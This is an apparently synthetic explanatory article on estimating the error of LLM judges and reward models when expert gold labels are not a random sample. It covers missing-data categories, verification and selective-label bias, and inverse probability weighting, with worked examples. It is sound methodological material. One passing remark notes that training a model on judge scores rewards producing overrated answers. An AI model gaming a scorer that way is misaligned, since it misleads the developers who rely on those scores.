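# Estimating proxy error when gold labels are not a random sample

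## What is proxy error, and what does a gold label tell us about it?

Developers of language models need to know how good their models' outputs are, but there are usually far too many for people to read, so they leave most of the grading to software. One common grader is a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. Another is an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's outputs. Either grade is a proxy for the judgment that matters, such as a doctor's or a lawyer's. To find out how good the proxy is, developers ask experts to grade some of the outputs, then compare the experts' grades with the software's. How much they learn depends heavily on which outputs the experts grade.

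Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers to medical questions. A judge scores every answer from 0 to 10, and doctors score 400 of them on the same scale. The judge's score is the *proxy score*, r, which is automatic and cheap to produce. The doctors' score is the *gold label*, v, which is expensive but trusted, so we treat it as the truth. *Proxy error* is the difference, e = r − v. A positive error means the judge overrates the answer. For example, if the judge gives an answer 9 and the doctors give it 4, then e = +5. If both grades are pass or fail, coded 1 and 0, then e is +1 for a bad answer that the judge passed, −1 for a good answer that the judge failed, and 0 otherwise.

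The *reference policy* is the model that wrote the answers ("policy" is the word in reinforcement learning for a system that chooses outputs). Its answers are the population on which the developer wants to know the error. A retrained model writes different answers, and the same judge may err more or less often on those. The *labelling probability*, ρ, is the chance that a given answer receives a gold label. If the doctors choose their 400 answers at random, ρ is 0.04 for every answer. If they favour short answers, ρ is higher for short answers than for long ones.

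*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes the same arrangement for pass-or-fail grades: a small "gold standard" set with both verdicts, and a much larger set with the judge's verdict alone. Its method assumes that both sets are independent random draws from one population. That condition fails whenever something other than chance picks the answers that the doctors see. (Even r can be missing in practice. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a test of 14 LLM judges, about 18,000 of 193,000 outputs ended up without a verdict because the judging step failed, and smaller judges failed more often. The definitions above assume this problem away.)

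Since r is recorded for every answer, a gold label determines e for that answer, but on its own it doesn't determine e for any other. Suppose the grades are pass or fail and the doctors find the judge wrong on 20 of their 400 answers. The judge is then wrong on at least 20 of the 10,000 answers and at most 9,620, so its error rate is between 0.2% and 96.2%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such bounds, which follow from the labels alone, from a confidence interval, which also depends on how the auditors chose their sample. Nearly everything we can learn about the 10,000 answers from 400 labels depends on how the 400 were chosen.

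### Error rate, mean error and tail

A developer may want to know how often the judge is wrong, how far off it is on average, or how likely it is to be badly wrong and by how much. These are different properties of the same 10,000 errors, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another, as the two invented judges below show.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with e = 0 | 7,000 | 9,200 |
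| Answers with e = −1 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Answers with e = +1 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Answers with e = +8 | 0 | 200 |
| Error rate | 30% | 8% |
| Mean error | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Share with e of 5 or more | 0% | 2% |

The judges have the same mean error because overrating and underrating cancel out. Judge B looks much better on the error rate, but that measure counts a miss of one point the same as a miss of eight, and Judge B gives a 9 to 200 answers that deserve a 1. These errors do harm when somebody uses the scores to choose answers. If only 1,000 answers score 9 or more and the developer publishes those, a fifth of what patients read is close to worthless. Training a model to earn high scores carries the same danger, since producing overrated answers is an easy way to earn them. For such uses, the upper tail of e matters most. Analysts can summarise it by the chance that e exceeds some threshold,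 or by the moment-generating function M(t), the average of exp(t·e), which gives large positive errors exponentially more weight.

Pass-or-fail grades have no long tail, but they have a similar problem when most outputs are good. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time but misses every bad answer. Real judges also tend to approve too readily. In *Beyond Consensus*, all 14 judges recognised about 58% of the valid outputs as valid, but all 14 recognised only 2% of the invalid outputs as invalid. All 14 missed 26% of the invalid outputs, so a vote among them would not have caught those. Choi and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, judging answers on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, gave the right verdict on 70% of answers but accepted about 40% of the wrong ones.

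### Why some outputs have no gold label

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made some data go missing. His answer led to the standard vocabulary for classifying missing data, which applies directly to gold labels.

Labels are *missing completely at random* when ρ is the same for every output. This is the case when the doctors choose their 400 answers at random, so the 400 are representative of the 10,000.

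Gold labels are *missing at random* when ρ varies, but only with things that the developer has recorded for every output. Suppose that the clinic sends its doctors 10% of the answers that the judge scored below 5, and 1% of the rest. Low-scoring answers are then overrepresented in the labelled set. The developer can see exactly how the set is skewed, because the judge's score r is recorded for all 10,000 answers and answers with the same r all have the same chance of being labelled.

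Gold labels are *missing not at random* when ρ still depends on v, or on e, after accounting for everything recorded. Suppose that the doctors check an answer when a patient complains about it, and that two answers have the same topic, length and score of 8, but one is sound and the other harmful. The harmful one is more likely to draw a complaint and so be labelled. Since both answers have the same r, they differ in e as well as v, so the chance of being labelled depends on the error that the developer wants to measure.

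Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show how this can bias an analysis. They took 46,418 housing records with known prices, hid most of the prices, and made expensive homes two, five or ten times as likely to keep theirs. They then estimated how price relates to income, night-time light and road length, using both the ordinary method, which uses only labelled records, and several versions of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which averages predictions over all records and corrects that average with the errors seen on labelled ones. Every method gave biased answers, and the bias generally grew as the preference for expensive homes grew stronger. The ordinary method was sometimes close to the truth by luck. The researchers could check the estimates because they had hidden the prices themselves. An analyst whose prices are actually missing can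 compare labelled and unlabelled records only on what is recorded for both, which is why Song and colleagues call the assumption that the two groups match largely untestable.

Writers use "missing at random" in two senses. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that Rubin's 1976 paper did not mention "missing completely at random", and that his definition of "missing at random" concerned only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. Most later writers mean a stronger condition, which applies to every pattern the process could have produced. Two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, once disagreed about a dataset in which the chance of recording each value depended on the value itself, but every value happened to be recorded. Heitjan held that the data were missing at random and Diggle that they were not, and each was right under the definition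 he used. Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, later named the stronger condition "missing always at random". The definitions above use the stronger condition, which is the natural one for judging a labelling procedure, because a procedure that favours bad answers is faulty even in a week when it happens to pick a balanced set.

None of these terms describes the labels alone, because each also refers to what the developer recorded. Suppose half of the 10,000 answers respond to easy questions and half to hard ones. The judge is wrong on 4% of the easy half and 20% of the hard half, so its true error rate is 12%. Its scores look much the same in both halves. The doctors prefer easy questions, so they label 350 easy answers and 50 hard ones, chosen at random within each half. On average, they will find 14 errors among the easy answers and 10 among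 the hard ones, which gives a measured error rate of 24 in 400, or 6%, half the true rate.

If the developer recorded the difficulty of each question, the estimate is easy to correct. The labelled answers show error rates of 4% in one half of the population and 20% in the other, which average to 12%. This correction requires some labels in each half, a condition that statisticians call positivity. If nobody recorded the difficulty, the doctors, the 400 labels and the 24 errors are the same, but ρ now depends on an unrecorded variable that is correlated with error. The labels are then missing not at random, and the developer cannot tell from the remaining data that 6% is too low. The missing record would not bias the estimate if the judge were equally accurate on easy and hard questions.

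*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* makes the same point with a weighing scale that fails to register more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. The readings are missing at random if somebody recorded the surface and the failures on each surface happen by chance. A scale that fails more often under heavy objects is harder to deal with, because the chance of a missing reading depends on the weight itself.

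### Selection, too few labels and mistaken labels

The doctors' preference for easy questions is a *selection* problem. People often confuse it with having too few labels, partly because asking for more labels seems like a sensible response to both.

When the doctors choose answers at random, labeling more of them does make the estimate more accurate. If the true error rate is 12%, an estimate from a random sample of 400 will be within about 3 percentage points of it most of the time, and an estimate from 4,000 will be within about 1. Rare errors require larger samples. If the judge makes a disastrous mistake on just 5 of the 10,000 answers, a random sample of 400 will miss all five by chance about 82% of the time. A larger random sample makes this less likely.

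When gold labels are selected, collecting more of them may not reduce the bias, but it makes the estimate look more precise. If the doctors who prefer easy questions label 4,000 answers in the same proportions, 3,500 easy and 500 hard, they find about 140 errors among the easy answers and 100 among the hard ones. The measured rate is again 6%, but the usual 95% confidence interval shrinks from roughly 3.7–8.3% to 5.3–6.7%. Both intervals exclude the true rate of 12%. The estimate starts to move toward 12% only after about 5,700 labels, when the doctors run out of easy answers and have to label hard ones.

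Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the gap between a sample average and the population average. In the terms used here it reads

measured mean error − true mean error = c × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where f is the share of outputs with a label, σ is the standard deviation of e across all outputs, and c is the correlation, across all outputs, between having a label and the size of e. (For an error rate, replace e by 1 where the judge is wrong and 0 where it is right.) The formula is plain algebra and assumes nothing about how the labels arose. Drawing by lot keeps c close to zero. In the example with 400 labels, f is 0.04, the square root is about 4.9, σ is about 0.32, and c comes to −0.038. A correlation that most people would dismiss as nothing has halved the apparent error rate.

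For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. At that correlation, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 doses. The largest, with about 250,000 responses a week through Facebook, was 17 percentage points too high in May 2021, and in April it was less accurate than a random sample of 10 would have been. An online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by random sampling of postal addresses, was about 4 points off. The Census Bureau's survey was 14 points too high even after adjusting for race and education, so adjusting for recorded characteristics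 may leave much of the bias in place. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a survey with 2,700.

The formula also applies to judges and doctors, but the alarming ratios carry over only in part, because they depend on the size of the population. In a set of 10,000 answers with 400 labels, a correlation of −0.005 shifts a 12% error rate by less than one point, which is well within sampling noise. With 10 million answers and 4,000 labels, the same correlation shifts it by about 8 points. A slightly skewed choice of answers can therefore ruin the estimate when a developer audits the full log of a popular product, even though the same skew would do little harm in a small test set.

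All of this assumes that the gold labels are correct. Meng says his formula applies only where the recorded values can be trusted, and sometimes they can't be. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a contract-review system in which software turned annotators' feedback into gold labels by searching the metadata for a certain string. If the string was absent, the software entered "non-violative", even if the annotator had explicitly written that the clause broke the rules. One agreement was labeled compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The model under test spotted the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the correct answer as wrong.

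Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, observe that mistakes in gold labels persist because benchmark labels are frozen at release and later benchmarks copy them. They used a statistical method from educational testing to find labels that are probably wrong, then measured how often reward models agreed with those labels. One frontier reward model agreed 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers, possibly because its training included the benchmark. A proxy that has learned the mistakes in the gold labels has zero measured error on the mislabeled outputs, even though it is wrong about them.

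Choi and colleagues calculate the distortion for pass-or-fail grades. Let θ be the true share of good answers, s the share of good answers that the experts approve, and α the share of bad answers that they approve by mistake. The share of answers the experts approve then differs from θ by α(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ. If 90% of the answers are good and the doctors reject 5% of the good ones and approve 10% of the bad ones, they will report 86.5% instead of 90%. A flawless judge would look wrong on 5.5% of the answers. Sampling the answers at random doesn't reduce this error, and neither does collecting more labels from the same doctors. The developer can estimate s and α, and correct for them, using a set of cases on which several experts have settled the right answer. Without that, or some other knowledge of how reliable the doctors are, a single label per answer generally cannot determine the true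 share of good answers, however many answers are labeled.

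## Which outputs get a gold label, and how does that distort measured error?

Choosing outputs at random takes planning, and it requires experts to grade some answers that are long, obscure or tedious. Developers therefore often work with labels that exist because a unit test covered the task, a reviewer had spare time, a judge flagged the output, or a customer complained. Any of these reasons may be correlated with how wrong the proxy is. If so, the proxy's error on labelled outputs will differ from its error on all outputs, and a short calculation gives the difference.

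### The covariance identity

Take N outputs, where output i has proxy error eᵢ and labelling probability ρᵢ. Write E for the average over all N outputs. The expected number of labels is the sum of the ρᵢ, or N × E[ρ]. Each output adds its error to the labelled total with probability ρᵢ, so the expected total is N × E[ρe]. Dividing the total by the number of labels gives the mean error that the developer will measure, apart from sampling noise:

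measured mean error = E[ρe] / E[ρ].

By definition, Cov(e, ρ) = E[ρe] − E[ρ]E[e]. Dividing this by E[ρ] gives

measured mean error − true mean error = Cov(e, ρ) / E[ρ].

The derivation requires no assumption about what determines ρ, so the identity holds even when ρ depends on e. Meng's formula applies the identity to a set of labels already drawn, where ρ is 1 for every labelled output and 0 for every other. Uneven labelling adds no bias as long as ρ is uncorrelated with the error. Doubling every ρ doubles both the covariance and E[ρ], so collecting more labels in the same way leaves the bias unchanged.

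Suppose a judge grades 8,000 easy outputs and gets 2% wrong, and grades 2,000 hard ones and gets 30% wrong. It makes 160 + 600 = 760 errors, so its true error rate is 7.6%. Reviewers label 20% of the easy outputs and 2% of the hard ones. On average they find 32 errors in 1,600 easy outputs and 12 errors in 40 hard ones, so the measured error rate is 44/1,640, or 2.7%. The measured rate is too low because the hard outputs produce 79% of the judge's errors but receive only 2.4% of the labels. The identity gives the same gap, since E[ρ] is 0.164 and the covariance is about −0.0081, and their ratio is −4.9 percentage points.

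If the reviewers instead label 2% of the easy outputs and 20% of the hard ones, they measure an error rate of 22%. Labelling that depends on the error itself can distort the figure even more. If complaints lead experts to label 30% of the outputs that the judge got wrong and 3% of those it got right, they will find about 228 errors in 505 labels, or 45%. The odds of an error among the labelled outputs are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two labelling probabilities, which here is ten.

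### Tasks that are cheap to check

Software can mark a multiple-choice answer or run a program against unit tests with almost no human effort, so these tasks get gold labels in bulk. *Beyond Consensus* contrasts them with feedback on students' faulty programs, where many different comments could be right and there is no quick way to check which are. Experts needed an estimated 200 person-hours to label the feedback that five models wrote on 366 programs.

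When labels come from automatic checks, ρ depends on the type of task. The measured error is usually too low, because a task with one right answer leaves the judge less to interpret. On the programming feedback, individual judges typically rejected fewer than 25% of the bad comments. A developer who validated those judges only on multiple-choice questions might never notice the weakness. The study covered only feedback on code, so it is hard to tell from it how much worse judges do on open-ended tasks. Relying on automatic checks also makes the labelling probability zero for open-ended tasks, so positivity fails, and adding more multiple-choice questions won't help.

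Labeling time also varies within a type of task. A reviewer can check a ten-line program in minutes but may need days for a large one, so short programs are more likely to get labels. This also usually makes the measured error too low, because a judge has more chances to overlook something in a long, intricate output.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is an extreme case. METR, a research organisation, rates an AI system by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. Every task therefore needs a human time, and the gold label is a measured time, while the proxy is an estimate. The 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number with measured times fell from six to five. The other 26 have only estimates. Paying skilled people to spend a day or more on each task is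 expensive, which probably explains much of the shortage.

These long tasks matter most for rating the strongest systems, but nobody can tell from five measured times how far off the other 26 estimates are, or in which direction. The larger suite narrowed METR's confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR computes these intervals by resampling tasks and runs, which cannot reveal an error shared by the estimated times.

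Sometimes reviewers cover only one batch of outputs, and the direction of the resulting bias is unknown. In *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, Chang and Zhu (2026) audited a private system that generates Japanese care reports for testing. Software had planted 69 errors, either omissions or fabrications, across 47 of the system's notes. Human reviewers had finished 22 of the 47 notes, all from one cohort. They confirmed 22 of the planted errors, rejected 9 as not being errors, and added 79 that the software had not listed.

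Reviewers therefore confirmed 71% of the planted errors that have a verdict. The usual 95% interval runs from 53% to 84%, but it assumes random sampling, and Chang and Zhu do not claim that the reviewed notes are a random sample. The other 38 planted errors have no verdict. The overall confirmed share would be 31.9% if reviewers rejected all of them and 87.0% if they confirmed all of them. The 79 additions are also evidence about only one cohort, and an unreviewed note with no added errors may still contain other errors.

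The same audit found that the system had made a more basic mistake by storing its planted errors under a name meant for a judge's findings. Feeding them to the scoring code would give the "judge" a precision of 0.71, although the records contained no independent judge output for those notes. More reviewing would not have fixed this, because the experts were checking the wrong proxy.

### Outputs that the proxy flags

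Experts often see an output because the proxy scored it badly. The labelling probability then depends on r, which the developer has on record. This selection also limits which errors can appear. When grades are pass or fail, a flagged output has r = 0, so e is either 0 or −1. Experts who label only flagged outputs never see a bad output that the proxy passed, and the mean error they measure can't be above zero.

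Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, the gold standard, to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancers in men below it.

Cronin and Vickers give an invented example of a screening programme with 500 patients. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan is abnormal for 50 of the 55 with cancer (91%) and normal for 35 of the 60 without it (58%). A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 assumes that patients without a biopsy resemble those with the same scan result who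 had one. Under that assumption, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer. The scan is then abnormal for only 57% of all patients with cancer, but normal for 91% of those without it.

The same labels make the scan look better at finding cancer but less accurate overall. It was wrong for 30 of the 115 patients who had a biopsy, or 26%, but for only 17% of all 500 patients once the missing biopsy results are filled in. A developer who reviews mostly flagged outputs should likewise expect the judge to seem to catch nearly every bad output and raise far too many false alarms.

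The problem is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another review found verification bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease, and a third review found it in 54% of 112 studies from major journals.

Researchers occasionally examine people whom doctors would normally leave alone. *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* reports on a trial that recommended a biopsy to every man still free of cancer after seven years. Of the 5,587 men who started with a low PSA and had at least one biopsy, 1,225 (21.9%) had cancer. Ordinary practice would have left many of those cancers out of estimates of the test's error. Even this trial had gaps, since about a third of the men never had a biopsy, and some had one because their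 PSA had risen or an examination was abnormal.

A related problem arises when flagged cases get a better check than the rest. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the gold-standard test, and the researchers relied on a different standard for the other 74. Giving positive results the better check tends to inflate both the share of sick patients that a test detects and the share of healthy patients that it clears. The equivalent for language models would be to have a doctor check the flagged answers and a non-specialist quickly check the rest.

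### An audit with three samples

Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, measured the same judges on labels sampled in different ways. Their system generates questions about a telecom customer database and SQL queries to answer them. A judge, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, decided whether each query was faithful to its question. Analysts kept noticing that it rejected good queries for bad reasons, so two of the authors labelled 234 queries, mostly ones the judge had flagged. They also labelled a spot check of 200 others.

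The table gives Cohen's κ, which measures agreement with the human labels. A κ of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | 234 mostly flagged queries | 200 spot checks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

In the flagged set, gpt-4o-mini had rejected 148 of the 192 faithful queries and passed 6 of the 42 unfaithful ones. Its error rate was 66%, and its mean error, with a pass coded as 1, was −0.61. In about two-thirds of the false alarms, the judge rejected the query for not excluding unusual but legitimate codes, such as "E" or "z" in a column of grades. Selecting flagged queries concentrated these mistakes in the sample, which helped diagnose the fault but made the judge look far less accurate than it usually was.

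The choice of queries also affected results for judges that had no part in it. Qwen and Opus agree less with people on the set that gpt-4o-mini flagged, probably because it contains more borderline cases. About 82% of the queries in each set are faithful, so a different share of unfaithful queries can't explain the gap. Developers who test a new judge on cases the old one flagged may therefore underrate the new judge.

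Liu and colleagues describe the spot check as uniformly random, but it contains 140 queries that Qwen called faithful, 20 with minor issues and 40 that it called unfaithful. These round numbers suggest quotas. In the pool of queries left after the first 234, Qwen's verdicts split roughly 85%, 4% and 10%, so a random 200 should contain about 21 that it called unfaithful, and chance would almost never produce 40. All four of Qwen's errors in the spot check were among those 40, so oversampling them raises its measured error rate. The raw rate is 2%, but weighting the verdicts by their shares in the pool lowers it to about 1%. Liu and colleagues do weight by verdict when they estimate the share of faithful queries, and get 90.6% instead of 82%.

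The same team also ran the four judges on BIRD-financial, a public set of 106 questions with queries written by experts. The judges between them flagged 65 of the expert queries, and the authors found real bugs in 27. In one, the question was about a date in 1998 but the query searched for a date in 1997. Qwen flagged 85% of the 27 bugs, but this figure is again subject to verification bias, because the authors classified only the flagged queries. Any bugs in the other 41 are missing from the total. If those 41 queries contained ten bugs, Qwen's share would drop to 62%.

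### Outputs on which judges disagree

Developers with two judges can save effort by sending experts only the outputs on which the judges disagree. Liu and colleagues did this with a third sample of 382 queries, which included all 182 in the pool that Qwen had faulted and a random 200 that it had called faithful. Qwen and Opus disagreed on 96, and only those received gold labels. Qwen was right on 57 of them and Opus on 39.

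Qwen was right 59% of the time here, against 98% in the spot check. Part of the drop seems to come from stricter counting, with "minor issue" treated as a separate verdict. Most of it comes from selecting cases where the two judges disagreed. When two judges give different verdicts, at most one can be right, so their accuracies on such a set can't add up to more than 100%, even if both are nearly perfect elsewhere. Disagreements are useful for deciding which judge is better, because the judges score the same wherever they agree, but they greatly overstate how often either one is wrong.

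Under this scheme, experts never see the mistakes that the judges share. Liu and colleagues have no gold labels for the 286 sampled queries on which Qwen and Opus agreed. Shared mistakes can be numerous. In *Beyond Consensus*, rejecting every output that at least four of the 14 judges called invalid caught only 30.9% of the invalid outputs. Any two of those judges would usually both have passed the other invalid outputs, so a search for disagreements would have missed most of them. The labels therefore overstate how often each judge errs and omit the errors that both judges make.

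### Outputs that somebody has already accepted

In many fields, people learn the truth about a case only if an earlier decision went a certain way. Computer scientists named this the *selective labels* problem in 2017, in work on bail. A court can find out whether a defendant would commit another crime if released only when the judge releases that person. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the same problem at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. The county sees whether a child later enters care only for calls that staff chose to investigate.

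These settings are harder than a simple screening test for two reasons. First, judges and call workers respond to things that nobody records, so labels may be missing not at random. Second, some cases have no chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release, so a risk score for them can only extrapolate from other defendants. Methods for selective labels have to add an assumption about such groups, such as that experts are right when they all agree.

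Lenders face this problem when they test a credit score, because they see repayments only from applicants who received a loan. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had accepted 39,579 applicants and rejected 18,047. It had also approved 1,967 at random, including people it would normally have refused. Of the applicants approved at random, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way.

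Selection can't account for that whole gap. Even if every rejected applicant would have failed to pay, the rate across all applicants would be only about 58%. The random group must have differed in some other way too, perhaps because Monedo approved it at a different time. The same researchers also ran a simulation, which avoids this problem because they knew every applicant's outcome. Their credit score seemed to let through about 1.4% bad loans when they tested it on past accepted applicants. The figure was about 21% when they tested it on new applicants from the full population.

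Language-model outputs are selected in similar ways. A filter may delete low-scoring answers before anyone sees them, or an editor may forward only the promising ones. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, write that human reviewers tend to focus on fluent or high-impact outputs and skip weaker or ambiguous ones. They offer this as background to their method and do not measure how often it happens.

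A proxy usually looks too accurate when only previously accepted outputs get gold labels, especially if it approves too readily. Suppose a judge passes 96% of good outputs and rejects 25% of bad ones, much like the judges in *Beyond Consensus*. If half of a model's raw outputs are bad, the judge is wrong on 39.5% of them. If an editor first removes most of the bad ones, leaving a set that is 7.5% bad, the same judge is wrong on only 9.3%. Its error rate falls because fewer of the outputs are bad, although it still rejects only 25% of the bad ones. If the proxy itself decided which outputs to accept, the labelled set also excludes all the good outputs it wrongly rejected.

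### Reasons that the proxy cannot see

A reviewer who doesn't understand an output may skip it. Whether this happens depends on the reviewer's knowledge and the output's clarity, and developers seldom record either. Skipping usually makes the measured error too low, because the judge may well misgrade an output that an expert can't follow. In the BIRD-financial audit, 16 of the 65 flagged queries belonged to ambiguous questions with several defensible answers. Liu and colleagues put those in a separate category. If they had skipped them, the share of flags that pointed to a real bug would have risen from 42% to 55%.

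Similarly, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's measured human times are averages over successful attempts, so somebody who gives up contributes no time. If slow workers are more likely to give up, the average will be too short for people in general. However, METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people in its tests know less about the context than a professional doing the same work in an ordinary job.

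Other hidden factors make a label more likely. For example, an expert may review an answer that the judge scored highly because a patient who followed it became ill. The high-scoring answers with labels will then include unusually many bad ones, and the judge's scores may seem unrelated, or even inversely related, to quality.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports such a reversal in heart medicine. The researchers trained three models to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The training data came from emergency patients who had undergone catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. Each model's score is the chance that it gives a patient with the outcome a higher risk score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin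 toss. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterised patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478 among patients who had no such test, which means that untested patients with higher risk scores tended to do better.

Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal ECG usually undergoes catheterisation only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or a blood result. Tested patients with normal-looking ECGs therefore have a high rate of disease, and a model trained on them learns to associate a normal ECG with higher risk. Among untested patients, the association disappears or reverses.

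Some of the drop could come from the two sets of scores using different outcomes. Untested patients have no catheterisation result, so the researchers instead counted deaths and other major heart problems within 30 days. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because models trained only on kinds of heart attack that show up on an ECG still scored between 0.680 and 0.709.

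## When can reweighting recover the true error distribution?

In the easy-and-hard example above, reviewers labelled 20% of the easy outputs and 2% of the hard ones, and measured an error rate of 2.7% when the true rate was 7.6%. A developer who knows both labelling rates can correct the estimate by weighting each hard label ten times as much as each easy one. The same weights also correct the mean error and the tail of the error distribution. This works only under two conditions, one about why labels are missing and one about which outputs could have received them.

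### The two conditions

Let x be everything the developer has recorded about an output, such as its proxy score, topic, length and difficulty, and let ρ(x) be the probability that an output with record x gets a gold label.

The first condition is that labels are missing at random, so that labelling is unrelated to error among outputs with the same x. (Since x includes the proxy score r, two such outputs with the same gold label v also have the same e, so it makes no difference whether we state the condition for v or for e.)

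The second condition, positivity, is that ρ(x) is above zero for every x that occurs. Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns*, use a slightly stronger condition, that the labelling probabilities stay above some fixed positive minimum. Very small probabilities cause separate problems, which we discuss later.

Let h(e) be any function whose average we want to know. If h(e) = e, the average is the mean error. If h(e) is 1 when the proxy is wrong and 0 when it is right, the average is the error rate. If h(e) is 1 when e is at most t and 0 otherwise, the average is the share of outputs with an error no larger than t, and repeating this for every t gives the whole error distribution. If h(e) = exp(t·e), the average is the moment-generating function at t.

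We write μ(x) for the average of h(e) among all outputs with record x. If labels are missing at random, the labelled outputs with that record have the same average, and positivity means that a large enough audit will contain some of them. The developer can therefore learn μ(x) for every x from the labels. The developer also knows how common each x is, because x is recorded for every output. Averaging μ(x) over all outputs gives the true average of h(e).

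This argument fails without positivity, even if labels are missing at random. If reviewers never labelled a hard output, the judge's error rate on hard outputs could be anything from 0% to 100%, and its overall error rate anything from 1.6% to 21.6%.

### Inverse probability weighting

The simplest way to use these conditions is to count each labelled output 1/ρ(x) times. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, credits this method, *inverse probability weighting*, to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. Let Lᵢ be 1 if output i has a gold label and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

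(1/N) × Σ Lᵢ h(eᵢ) / ρ(xᵢ),

where the sum runs over all N outputs. Unlabelled outputs contribute zero, so nobody needs to know their errors. To see why it works, consider the outputs with one particular record x. On average, L is ρ(x) and h(e) is μ(x). Because L and e are unrelated among these outputs, the average of their product is ρ(x) × μ(x). Dividing by ρ(x) leaves μ(x), and averaging over all outputs gives the true average of h(e).

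In the example, each easy label has a weight of 1/0.20 = 5 and each hard label has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. The 32 easy errors and 12 hard ones then count as 32 × 5 + 12 × 50 = 760 errors in 10,000 outputs, or 7.6%, which is the true rate. Suppose instead that the grades ran from 0 to 10, and that 3 of the 40 hard labels but none of the easy ones showed an error of 5 points or more. With the same weights, the estimated share of such errors would be 3 × 50 = 150 in 10,000, or 1.5%.

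The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 40 labels, the error rate on hard outputs has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/40), or about 7.2 percentage points. Hard outputs make up a fifth of the population, so they contribute about 1.4 points to the standard error of the overall rate. The 1,600 easy labels contribute only 0.3 points. The combined standard error is about 1.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 4.7% to 10.5%. A simple random sample of about 320 outputs would have been just as precise as these 1,640 labels.

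### Outcome modelling and the doubly robust estimator

A developer can also predict the missing errors without using ρ. *Outcome modelling* trains a model m(x) on the labelled outputs to predict h(e) from the record x, then averages its predictions over all outputs. In the example, the model might predict an error rate of 2% for easy outputs and 30% for hard ones. The average prediction is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%, the same answer as weighting.

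The methods give different answers when the record is more detailed. Suppose x includes length and topic, and hardly any labels cover long legal answers. Weighting would rely on those few labels. A model would also use labels for short legal answers and long medical ones, which makes its estimate steadier but requires the patterns in those answers to hold for long legal ones. In *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*, Seaman, White and colleagues (2012) compare weighting with multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with values drawn from a model. They describe imputation as generally more efficient but more complex, and warn that a poor weighting or imputation model can cause serious bias when much of the data is missing. Gold labels are usually missing for most outputs. A model also predicts values for outputs that had no chance of a label, so a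 developer can overlook a failure of positivity.

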